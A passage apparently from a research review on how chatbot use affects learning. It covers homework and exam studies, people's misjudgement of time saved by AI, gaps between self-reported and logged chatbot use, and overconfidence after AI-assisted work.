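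Parallel score trends before adoption don't rule out another change that happened at the same time as adoption. A pupil who loses interest in school in March may start handing homework to a chatbot and also stop revising. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users saw their average fall that far within six months. If sudden slumps were common, they should also have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. This is a good argument against slumps explaining the whole loss, but they could still explain some of it.

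The size of the loss is less credible than its direction. The loss is 1.4 standard deviations of the monthly average, enough to move an average pupil to roughly the bottom tenth, yet the time saved on homework was only about 5% to 6% of weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues think other factors probably contributed, such as pupils also using AI for smaller assignments. The study cautiously supports the conclusion that regular use of AI for homework lowered exam results in this county, but the 20% figure needs confirmation elsewhere. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of a commercial mathematics platform, also links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge.

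The evidence is weaker for the high-stakes entrance exams because the researchers had only one or two scores for each pupil. The average loss was about 7%, but among pupils who had started at least two years earlier it was 18% for college entrance and 24% for high-school entrance.

In the homework records, 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months finished their assignments in less than 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest non-users. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. This fits the lost-practice meaning of over-reliance, although the AI users who spent longer on homework may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter parents.

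### Whether the gap lasts

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the same people three times over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items without the chatbot. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

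Discussions with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while it was available. When people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Both measurements came just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News describes the drop as a fall from before the study started.

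The judgements at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, because people made them two weeks after last using the study's chatbot. These judgements were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher), so people had not clearly become better or worse at spotting fake news. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or tiredness caused part of the sharper fall after each discussion.

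The chatbot may not have caused even that fall. Everyone in the study used it, so there was no comparison group that judged news alone for four weeks. The researchers also divided 49 news items among the sessions, so the fake ones in week 4 may have been harder to spot.

Knowledge at Wharton describes a three-month study at chess clubs that offers stronger evidence of a lasting difference. Students who could get AI help whenever they liked improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students whose help the system controlled, and a gap remained weeks after training ended. The students with unlimited help therefore learned less, but they did not lose skill. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also practised less, which may account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui as showing lasting harm after undergraduates did coursework with AI.

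### Trials that found no harm, or a gain

Some trials found no clear harm, including one by Maier and colleagues in which the assistant gave guidance by default. The second fraction trial by Liu and colleagues did find harm, but the gaps on the two unaided tests, three points and six, are close enough that both teams may have measured the same small effect.

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who used the tool improved more, even though they spent less time, pressed fewer keys and reported less effort. People who only saw an AI-written letter, without practising, did as well as those who had practised with the tool.

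This is hard to reconcile with the view that learners always benefit from doing more of the work themselves. A good cover letter probably helps because it shows learners what to aim for and gives them a structure to copy next time, while the answer to a fraction problem can be right without showing how to reach it. By that reasoning, Nora might learn something from the chatbot's finished formula if she studied how it was built, but not if she only looked at the total in the cell.

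Examples also seem to have helped in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing cancer from medical images. People who had full AI assistance for the first 15 cases and then lost it diagnosed 88% of later cases correctly, compared with 82% for a group with less detailed assistance and 78% for people who never had assistance. More help went with more learning, whereas the fraction trials might suggest the opposite. However, the AI marked and assessed features in images and was not a chatbot. Learning to recognise a pattern from labelled examples is also different from learning to carry out a calculation.

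Teaching methods can change the result too. In a 2025 experiment by Kestin and colleagues, summarised by Strömberg and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active class. The experiment compared a tutor with a class, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot beats practising alone. In the Turkish school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor with built-in teaching support largely avoided the harm that unrestricted GPT-4 caused.

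Other trials found little difference. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's play in a board game while they had it, but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. Only people who explained their thinking to the AI on at least 40% of their turns did better than players without AI, by 1.78 discs a game. They may have been more thoughtful players to begin with, so the result doesn't show that telling everyone to explain their thinking would help.

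This evidence and the fraction trials suggest that harm is most likely when the chatbot supplies an answer that learners can use without seeing how to produce it. Hints and tutoring prompts reduce that risk, and good examples can make learning faster. The evidence is less clear on whether learners should always attempt a problem before asking the chatbot, because the programmers who worked through their own errors and the people who only read a cover letter both did well.

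### From set tasks to chosen ones

Most participants in these studies did tasks that somebody else had set. The Chinese pupils chose their own AI tools, but not their homework. An online worker can finish the job by copying 11 fraction answers, and a teenager can free up an evening by copying an assignment. Nora has less reason to copy, because she chose to learn spreadsheets and wants the choir's accounts to balance. But she may want the accounts done more than she wants to learn, and she won't take an exam that would show whether she has learned.

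*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised by choice on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to two elite competitions, those whose records showed more of a practice style associated with AI improved more slowly. The study found no such pattern among users who had qualified for those competitions. Although it is observational and concerns unusually committed programmers, it suggests that choosing to practise does not by itself protect people from learning less, and that some skilled learners use AI without falling behind.

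The comparison group in the fraction trials is another difficulty, because its members had no chatbot but practised the same problems for the same short session. Without a chatbot, Nora might have bought a manual and learned more, or given up in the first week and learned nothing. A trial in which everybody has to do the exercises misses the benefit to people who would otherwise give up, and they may be common among those who teach themselves.

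*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover AI use at scale but don't show who learned anything, and that controlled studies can measure learning only on a smaller scale. A more useful trial for someone like Nora would recruit people who already want to learn a skill, randomly offer half of them a chatbot, and let both groups study however they like. A few months later, it would test everyone without AI, including those who had given up.

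## Estimates of one's own chatbot use compared with records

People seem to have a rough idea of how much they use chatbots and a poorer idea of how they use them. The evidence is limited, even though chatbot accounts normally keep a history. The German survey produced two conflicting answers about time and had no records to check them against. Most studies that have records or observed behaviour compare them with answers from a different group of people.

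### Preferring to work alone

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 US adults recruited through Prolific. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The researchers wrote 12 pairs of short tasks, each with an easier and a harder version. One pair was to add 27 and 56 or to add seven numbers, and another was to give one word or five words that mean "enjoy". Even the harder tasks took less than five minutes.

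In the first experiment, 498 people each did four tasks, with an optional chatbot based on GPT-4o just below the answer box. The researchers compared their behaviour with the answers of a separate group, who read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one independently or with an AI model's help.

| Tasks | Preferred to use AI | Used AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | 20% | 38% |
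| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

Almost nobody wanted AI's help to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people given that task used the chatbot. When the tasks were analyzed individually, the gap between wanting help and using the chatbot was significant for eight of the 12 easier tasks and three of the 12 harder ones.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people do not realise how much they use AI on simple tasks. The use of two groups is not the main weakness of that conclusion, because a 14-point gap would still show that some people predict wrongly if both groups represented the same population and the researchers had asked one of them to predict its own behaviour. It would not show how many. If 33 of every 100 people expected to use AI and 47 used it, anywhere from 14 to 80 predictions could be wrong. Only 14 would be wrong if all 33 used AI and so did 14 others, but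 80 would be wrong if none of the 33 used it and 47 of the others did.

The wording is a bigger problem, because the question asked what people preferred to do, not what they expected to do. Nora, the choir treasurer, may prefer to add up in her head but know that she will use a chatbot if there is one on the screen. If everyone were like her, the gap would involve no misjudgement.

The two groups were also in different situations. Placing a chatbot under the answer box encourages people to use it, and may suggest that the researchers want them to. The people who only stated a preference might have imagined opening a separate program. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent at least one prompt as a user, including people who were curious or only wanted to check an answer they already had. The experiment therefore shows a gap between one group's average preference and another group's average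 behaviour, but not that any particular person misjudged their own use.

### The speedup illusion

In the second experiment, some people in a sample of 600 predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with AI, and how much effort each way would require. The rest predicted the effect of help from another, highly intelligent participant, and expected it to save far less time than the first group expected AI to save. In a second sample, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot, timed them, and asked them to rate their effort afterwards.

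| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort (1 to 7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues use the term speedup illusion for a predicted saving of time that is larger than the actual saving:

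predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

With their figures, this is

99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7 > 93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5

so people overestimated the saving by 48.2 seconds. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. Rearranging the same four numbers shows where the error came from:

(99.0 − 93.7) + (86.2 − 43.3) = 5.3 + 42.9 = 48.2

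Of the 48.2-second overestimate of the time AI would save, 42.9 seconds came from expecting the work with AI to take half as long as it did, and 5.3 seconds came from misjudging how long the tasks would take without it.

People using AI spent much of their time writing the prompt, which took 48.7 seconds on average, and most of the rest reading and using the reply. Those who pasted the task straight into the chatbot were quicker, but they still needed 66.2 seconds, well above the 43.3 seconds that the other sample had predicted. A faster or more capable chatbot would not remove most of this delay, because it came from the users rather than the model.

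The time saved varied widely between tasks. On the easier versions, AI made people about ten seconds slower, which implies that it saved them roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones. It saved nearly a minute and a half on writing a five-sentence product review, but added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make. A companion paper with 1,237 participants, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), found the same pattern, with AI saving 26 seconds on harder tasks and no time on easier ones. In the most striking case, a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it made them almost two minutes slower, partly because GPT-4o's explanations were long and hard to follow.

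Yu and colleagues again took predictions and times from separate samples, because people who have already thought about a task would probably do it faster. In the larger study, 307 people happened to be in both samples, but the researchers did not compare these people's predictions with their own times. Still, the predictions and times measured the same quantity, in seconds, so the difference between them is better evidence of a misjudgement than the gap between preference and use. People misjudged the time on average, but some individuals may have predicted well.

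The paper's claim that AI brought no meaningful savings of effort is less convincing. It comes from the first experiment, in which people who used AI reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). But those people chose when to use AI, and probably used it for tasks they found hard. The second experiment assigned AI use at random, and AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, although people also overestimated this saving. Someone who asks a chatbot to add 27 and 56 may therefore save effort, as they wanted, even if they save no time.

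The tasks were chores, and nobody was trying to learn from them. For learners, the illusion of saving time matters most with work they can nearly do alone. If Nora asks a chatbot for a formula to total a column because she thinks it will be quicker than typing one herself, she may lose a little practice and save no time. If she has no idea how to write the formula, she is probably right to expect the chatbot to save her a lot of time.

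### Using AI once and using it again

Trying the chatbot does not seem to correct the illusion. In Yu and colleagues' third experiment, 592 people were first assigned to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or only a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easier tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by working alone.

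People were randomly assigned to how they started, so having to use AI caused the extra use. Those who first worked alone used AI about as often as those who had only filled in the questionnaire, so working alone first did not reduce use. People who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that the easier tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Even so, participants generally agreed with that statement, so they knew that AI was slower for simple tasks, at least when asked directly after doing some.

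Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which use strengthens the illusion and the illusion encourages more use. That is possible, but participants made their choices minutes after the first tasks, so they may have just carried on as they had begun, or have learned how the chat window worked. The companion paper gives a little evidence from outside the laboratory. Frequent AI users did not expect a larger or smaller saving than other people, so months of experience may neither strengthen nor weaken the illusion.

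The third experiment also suggests another explanation for the result of the first. Participants in the first experiment did four tasks in a row, some easier and some harder, so someone who opened the chatbot for a hard task may have kept using it for an easy one. People who consider each task separately when saying how they would prefer to do it have no reason to account for that.

### What browsers record

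Records from people's own computers cover weeks of ordinary use and can be compared with the same people's estimates of that use. Emily McKinley and three colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 university students and 455 members of the public. According to *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025), AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. Most students rarely visited these sites, and a small number of people accounted for most of the traffic.

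McKinley and colleagues also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. Their answers correlated only moderately with the browsing records. People who said they used AI more did tend to visit AI sites more, but ranking individuals by their answers would put many of them in the wrong order.

Dolan doesn't give the exact correlation or say whether people overestimated or underestimated their use, and a correlation alone can't show which. If everybody reported twice their real use, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer was wrong. People could also be right on average while individuals greatly overestimated or underestimated their use.

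Gaps in the records explain some of the disagreement. The researchers could include only people who used Google Chrome, and browsing histories leave out phone apps. If Nora asks all her spreadsheet questions in a phone app, her browsing history contains none of them, and she would seem to be exaggerating when she correctly says that she uses a chatbot every day. Counting website visits may also understate chatbot use, because an hour's conversation on one page may produce fewer visits than ten minutes of searching. A chatbot that accounts for 1% of someone's visits could therefore take up a good deal more than 1% of their time online.

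People are no better at reporting other kinds of media use. In 2021, Parry and colleagues combined 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged use of digital media. Self-reports correlated only moderately with logs, according to *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, a blog post by Indeemo, a company that sells research tools. The post also describes an earlier study by Scharkow in which different characteristics predicted under-reporting and over-reporting. If the same is true of chatbots, researchers can't correct people's answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

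### Histories that people donate

A chat history exported from an account solves some of these problems because it contains the messages and the times the user sent them. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used survey questions written to match what an export can show, such as sessions per week, minutes per session and typical prompt length. Voncken surveyed 93 people and compared the answers of 24 donors among them, as a group, with 24 donated histories. To protect privacy, the thesis does not link anyone's answers to their history.

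The survey answers and chat histories matched fairly well on the amount of use. Minutes per session and activity on a typical day overlapped, and the survey answers implied only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories. The two sources differed on what people typed. The share of paragraph-length prompts was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, and the share of one-line prompts was 42 points lower. The histories also covered a median of four broad kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. Respondents were especially likely to leave out coding and translation.

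With 24 people in each group, 54 points is a difference of about 13 people, so the exact figures mean little. Part of the difference in tasks may also come from the question, since someone asked what they use ChatGPT for may name the main things and leave out a translation they needed once. But people could plausibly remember a long, careful prompt and forget the six short ones that followed it. For a learner, the forgotten messages could be important, because a request like "Just give me the formula" is short.

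OpenAI has an advantage over outside researchers because it can connect users' survey answers with their conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, linked 4,076 responses to a short survey with account identifiers. Classifiers labelled the users' voice conversations for signs of emotional involvement, without any person reading them. About 400 of the respondents held most of their conversations in English, which the classifiers required.

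People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed affection in a larger share of their conversations, and also asked for support and attributed human qualities to ChatGPT more often. Their descriptions of themselves broadly matched their behaviour. But a log can't provide a correct value for "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", so the result can't show whether people overstate or understate the friendship. The survey was mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. It did not test whether they knew how much they used it, or whether they used it to avoid learning something.

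The same paper summarises the trial by Fang and colleagues that linked longer use to emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers provided the ChatGPT accounts for the 981 participants, so the usage records and self-reports of dependence came from the same people. But the dependence was more about companionship than about getting answers.

Few studies of learners could make even this comparison. Ammari and colleagues, who collected whole ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates, deliberately kept no link between each history and the student it came from. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more suitable dataset, with 138,000 conversations from 300 people who also answered a survey about how often they used chatbots and why. Learning and education was the most common purpose, named by 71%. But the researchers accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days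 of activity, so the dataset cannot show how accurately light users estimate their own use.

People who agree to donate their records may also differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI companion service users, the 237 donors had used chatbots for longer than the non-donors and told them more about themselves. If donors are also unusually open in surveys, their answers will match their records better than most people's would.

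### Shame and fear of punishment

People can misreport their chatbot use because they forget some of it. They may also hide it because they expect others to disapprove, which psychologists call social desirability bias. This bias can affect even anonymous answers, because people like to look good to themselves.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested whether students underreport their AI use by asking 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and that of other students, on the theory that people will say about their peers what they won't admit about themselves. About 60% said that they used AI, but 90% said that the average student did. Imas explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the largest group of students reported using AI zero to one day a week, while the median estimate for a peer was four to five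 days.

Imas thinks the true share of users is close to 90%, but acknowledges that the researchers had no record of what students did. According to the University of Chicago's account of the paper, the reasoning is that students and their peers are the same population, so the two questions should produce about the same figure. This isn't quite right if the question was about the average student, as The Hechinger Report describes it. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student uses it, and every student could truthfully say so. The yes-or-no answers could therefore differ by 30 points even if everyone answered correctly. The answers about days per week are harder to explain this way.

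Students may also overestimate how much their peers use chatbots. They see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops and hear about it constantly, but don't see when others do without it. The Hechinger Report points out that students overestimate how much their peers drink for similar reasons. But students at another college, an elite one, hardly overestimated at all. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that they guessed, on average, that 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 61.6% said they used it themselves at least occasionally. So students' answers about themselves and about their peers don't always differ much, and the gap may depend on how researchers ask.

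Ling and colleagues described the gap in Chicago to another 98 undergraduates and asked them what caused it. Many mentioned shame, or the fear of seeming lazy or unable to do the work. One thought that students were afraid of expulsion. These explanations are believable, but they are opinions about why other people answered as they did, and some students thought instead that everyone overestimates everyone else's use.

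Interviews show more directly that students hide their use. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four US universities. Some closed the tab when a professor walked past, and one dimmed the screen. Several felt bad even when the course allowed AI. But they were hiding it from people in the same room and told the interviewers about it openly, so someone who conceals ChatGPT from a professor might still be honest in an anonymous survey.

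### When secrecy makes little difference

A list experiment is one way to test for fear of disclosure. Researchers show people several statements and ask only how many are true, not which ones. Half of the people also see a sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without it and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it as true, but nobody can tell which people did.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a list experiment to estimate how many Prolific research participants had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Of 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said they had. The list experiment, with 1,996 others, gave an estimate of 14.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance, so secrecy did not clearly make people more willing to admit it.

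The researchers then compared ChatGPT histories from 408 other participants with the times at which those people had been taking part in studies. At least once, 68.4% of them had received help from ChatGPT with a study. These people all used ChatGPT weekly, whereas about 63% of the survey group did. But even if nobody else had ever used it for a study, one would expect

0.63 × 0.684 = 0.43

or 43% of the survey group to have done so, about four times as many as admitted it.

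That calculation assumes that weekly users in the two groups behaved alike, but they may not have. The donors had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. An AI model identified the conversations that had helped with a study, and a few errors across so many submissions could wrongly count someone who had never used ChatGPT this way as having done so. On the other hand, most donors also used other chatbots, for which the researchers had no records.

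Forgetting could explain much of the gap. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of all submissions, and only 13.5% of the donors had received help with 2% or more of theirs. Someone who got such help three times in two years might not remember, or might think the question was about regular use. The list experiment may also have failed to remove the shame of admitting use. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025), a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that methods meant to reduce the bias can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Secrecy also doesn't help if people do not want to admit something to themselves.

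### Reasons to over-report

People report less use when others disapprove of it, but Imas suggests that they may exaggerate their use at work if their employer wants them to use AI and they feel they should be using it more. The same two questions could detect this, because people would then report more use for themselves than for their colleagues. The Chicago survey covered only students, so it did not test this prediction.

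People can also over-report without wanting to impress anyone. If Nora had a busy week with the choir's accounts just before a survey, she might describe that week as typical. Respondents in the Delft survey reported slightly more weekly sessions than their records showed, which fits this kind of error but could also be due to chance.

Nora has no professor who could punish her, and the choir is unlikely to mind how she learned to write formulas. Fear of punishment should therefore distort everyday learners' answers less than students' answers. Shame may still affect everyday learners' answers if they wanted to learn something by themselves, and people learning for work may have a manager who hopes to hear that they use AI a lot.

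Shame may also make people overstate their reliance. One of the first-year students in the interviews by Hamilton and colleagues felt bad even after asking only for an example problem, because it seemed as if the AI was "just doing everything for me". A student like that might understate how often they open a chatbot but exaggerate how much of their work it does. They would then seem less reliant than they are when asked about frequency, and more reliant in a questionnaire about dependence.

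## Feeling that one has learned compared with test results

People who answer questions with a chatbot's help often overestimate how many they got right, but it is less certain that they also overestimate how much they have learned. Nora, the choir treasurer, could remember every formula she asked for and still be wrong about whether she could write one herself. Researchers detect mistakes like this by asking people to judge their own performance or learning and comparing those judgments with test scores.

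### Two ways to misjudge a test

Suppose that Nora answers 20 questions about spreadsheets, expects to have 17 right and gets 13. The difference is her bias:

bias = estimated score − actual score = 17 − 13 = +4

A positive bias means that a learner is overconfident, and a negative one that she is underconfident. Bias does not show whether she knows which of her answers are wrong, so researchers ask how confident she is in each answer and check whether she is more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. If she isn't, her discrimination is poor.

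Omar, the other invented learner, also expects to get 17 answers right but gets 13. Both learners feel sure of 17 answers and unsure of three.

| | Right, sure | Right, unsure | Wrong, sure | Wrong, unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 13 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Omar | 11 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

Nora and Omar both have a bias of +4. But all three answers Nora doubts are wrong, so reviewing them would help her correct real mistakes. Omar would find only one mistake by reviewing the answers he doubts. He doubts 14% of his wrong answers and 15% of his right ones, so he can't use his confidence to decide what to study next.

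The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, there are 91 pairs to compare. Nora was more confident in the right answer in 39 pairs and equally confident in 52, so her AUC is (39 + 26) / 91 = 0.71. Omar was more confident in the right answer in 11 pairs and equally confident in 68, for an AUC of (11 + 34) / 91 = 0.49.

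### Mathematics classes in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, compares what students believed about their learning with how they did on an exam. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades.

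The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only notes and textbooks. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the answer if a student asked. The third had GPT Tutor, which was told to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

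The scores below for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Students' rating of their learning | Students' rating of their exam performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% | Comparison | Comparison |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
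| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | No clear difference | Higher |

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, reports that GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

The harm fits over-reliance in the sense of losing practice better than in the sense of accepting a chatbot's errors. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it the students' most common request, "What is the answer?" Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but did not clearly lower their scores on the matching exam problems. Students seem to have copied the answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong.

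After each exam, students rated how much they had learned from the session and how well they thought they had done. Students who had used GPT Base gave ratings similar to the control group's but scored lower on the exam. Students who had used GPT Tutor rated their own performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups had almost the same scores.

According to The Hechinger Report, the GPT Base students said they did not think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less. But the researchers asked how much the students had learned, not what difference the chatbot had made. A student who scored five percentage points lower because of GPT Base could not have seen that loss, because it was relative to a practice session the student never had. The students also answered in words, such as "Moderately" or "Above Average", so nobody can calculate whether, or by how much, the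 three groups overestimated or underestimated their scores.

The finding that GPT Base students did not notice the harm is also imprecise. Their exam scores were about 0.19 standard deviations lower. Their ratings of their own learning were 0.08 standard deviations lower on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.24 lower to 0.08 higher. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but the students could have sensed most of the loss or none of it. Their ratings of their exam performance were an estimated 0.02 lower (from about 0.17 lower to 0.13 higher), which makes it less likely that they noticed the full loss.

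The result for GPT Tutor is stronger evidence of an illusion, because students' ratings of their exam performance rose by 0.13 standard deviations while their scores did not rise. Bastani and colleagues also found that students in both chatbot groups would have given up more exam time for a chatbot's help than the control group would, about two minutes more for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor. They suggest that students may overvalue the tools, but the students may have noticed, correctly, that a chatbot raises scores while it is available.

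### Undergraduates who judged the effect correctly

A more recent experiment found that students judged AI's effect on them fairly well. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI while studying. All the students took a test straight afterwards, then took another test and wrote a second essay about a week later, all without AI.

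Unlike GPT Base, the AI in this study helped students. Those who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, when the other group averaged 56.3%, and 3.9 points higher a week later, when the other group averaged 50.0%. Graders also rated their second essays higher.

At the end, the researchers asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had been allowed to use it. Both groups estimated a gain. The average estimate was close to the measured effect among students who had been allowed to use AI, and too high among the others. Since the groups differed only by chance beforehand, having AI available probably made students' beliefs more accurate rather than giving them an illusion of learning.

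But an accurate average does not show that individual students knew what AI had done for them. The immediate test had only five multiple-choice questions, so an average gain of 7.2 points is about a third of a question. Each student's score could change only by whole questions, so some must have gained more than the average and others less, perhaps without knowing which group they were in.

People who generally expect AI to help will also look well calibrated whenever it does. If AI had made no difference in this experiment, the same optimistic estimates would have looked overconfident, as they did among the Turkish students who used GPT Tutor.

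When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects students in general, most of these undergraduates said that it can both help and harm, depending on how a student uses it. The chat logs were consistent with this. Students who had AI explain things to them kept an advantage a week later, while the few who mainly had it write for them did not, though students chose for themselves how to use it. But students can know that it is bad to have AI do the work without noticing that they are doing so, and the question about students in general tests only whether they know it.

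### Logic problems solved with ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of overconfidence comes from *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, 246 people in the United States did 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to use ChatGPT at least once for each. They scored about 13 on average, roughly three points more than people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research. But they thought they had scored about 17, showing the same bias as Nora in the example.

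They also rated their confidence in each answer as high, whether the answer was right or wrong. Even if someone had told them that they had made seven mistakes, they would have had trouble finding them.

In a second experiment, the researchers assigned 452 people to work with or without ChatGPT and offered a bonus for estimating their own score correctly. People with ChatGPT again scored higher and still overestimated their scores, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the overestimates. People without it also misjudged themselves, and the weakest of them had the largest bias. Dolan does not say which group overestimated more on average, so the account supports the claim that people stay overconfident when they use ChatGPT, but not the claim that ChatGPT makes them more overconfident.

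People who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more confident in their answers but judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this "really surprising" in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. It is less surprising if the measure relies on people's ratings of themselves, and the university describes the overconfident users as those who "considered themselves" more AI literate. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their score on a logic test. A direct test of AI knowledge would separate knowledge from self-assessment.

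Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people judged their performance with ChatGPT. They did not measure learning, since nobody had to solve similar problems alone afterwards. Most participants sent no more than one prompt per problem, and many just pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Someone who does that for 20 problems and then estimates their score is mostly estimating how good ChatGPT is at logic problems.

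This kind of bias depends on the chatbot as well as on the person. Suppose a newer chatbot gets 19 of the 20 problems right, and people paste in its answers and still expect to score 17. Their bias would now be −2, an apparent underestimate, although they would have done the same thing and learned just as little. As chatbots improve, people may overestimate their assisted scores less, or not at all, without becoming better judges of their own ability. Nora's belief that she could write a formula on a blank sheet would not become more accurate in this way, because her score there doesn't depend on the chatbot.

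### Choosing advice and being given it

People who choose to ask a chatbot may differ from people who only see its advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested both situations. Participants listed the steps they would take to organise events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, and rated their confidence in their own planning before and after planning each event. The researchers had prepared advice from GPT-4 beforehand and removed an important step. They also used GPT-4 to score how much of a model plan each participant's plan covered.

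In one experiment, 200 people could request advice, and they did so for 81% of events. Plans written with advice covered 55% of the model plan, compared with 27% for plans written without it. Among people who requested advice, those who had been more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Among people who declined it, those who had been more confident seemed to write more complete plans, but the link was too uncertain to distinguish from no link.

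In the other experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see the advice or not. More confident people wrote more complete plans, and seeing the advice did not clearly change this relationship. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that calibration suffers when people decide to rely on AI, not when they are merely exposed to it.

There may be a simpler explanation. People gave the confidence ratings used in this comparison before they saw any advice, so the advice could have changed their plans but not their ratings. Confident people copied less of the advice, and because it was long and detailed, copying it was a good way to get a high score. A confident planner who wrote a short plan of their own could therefore score lower than an unsure one who pasted in GPT-4's, even if both knew how good they were at planning a camping trip.

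The paper also reports that seeing AI advice increases people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. In the randomised experiment, average self-confidence after planning was nearly the same with and without advice. With advice, people's ratings afterwards matched their earlier ratings less closely. Those who had started out unsure ended up a little more confident than they would have been without advice, and those who had started out sure ended up a little less confident.

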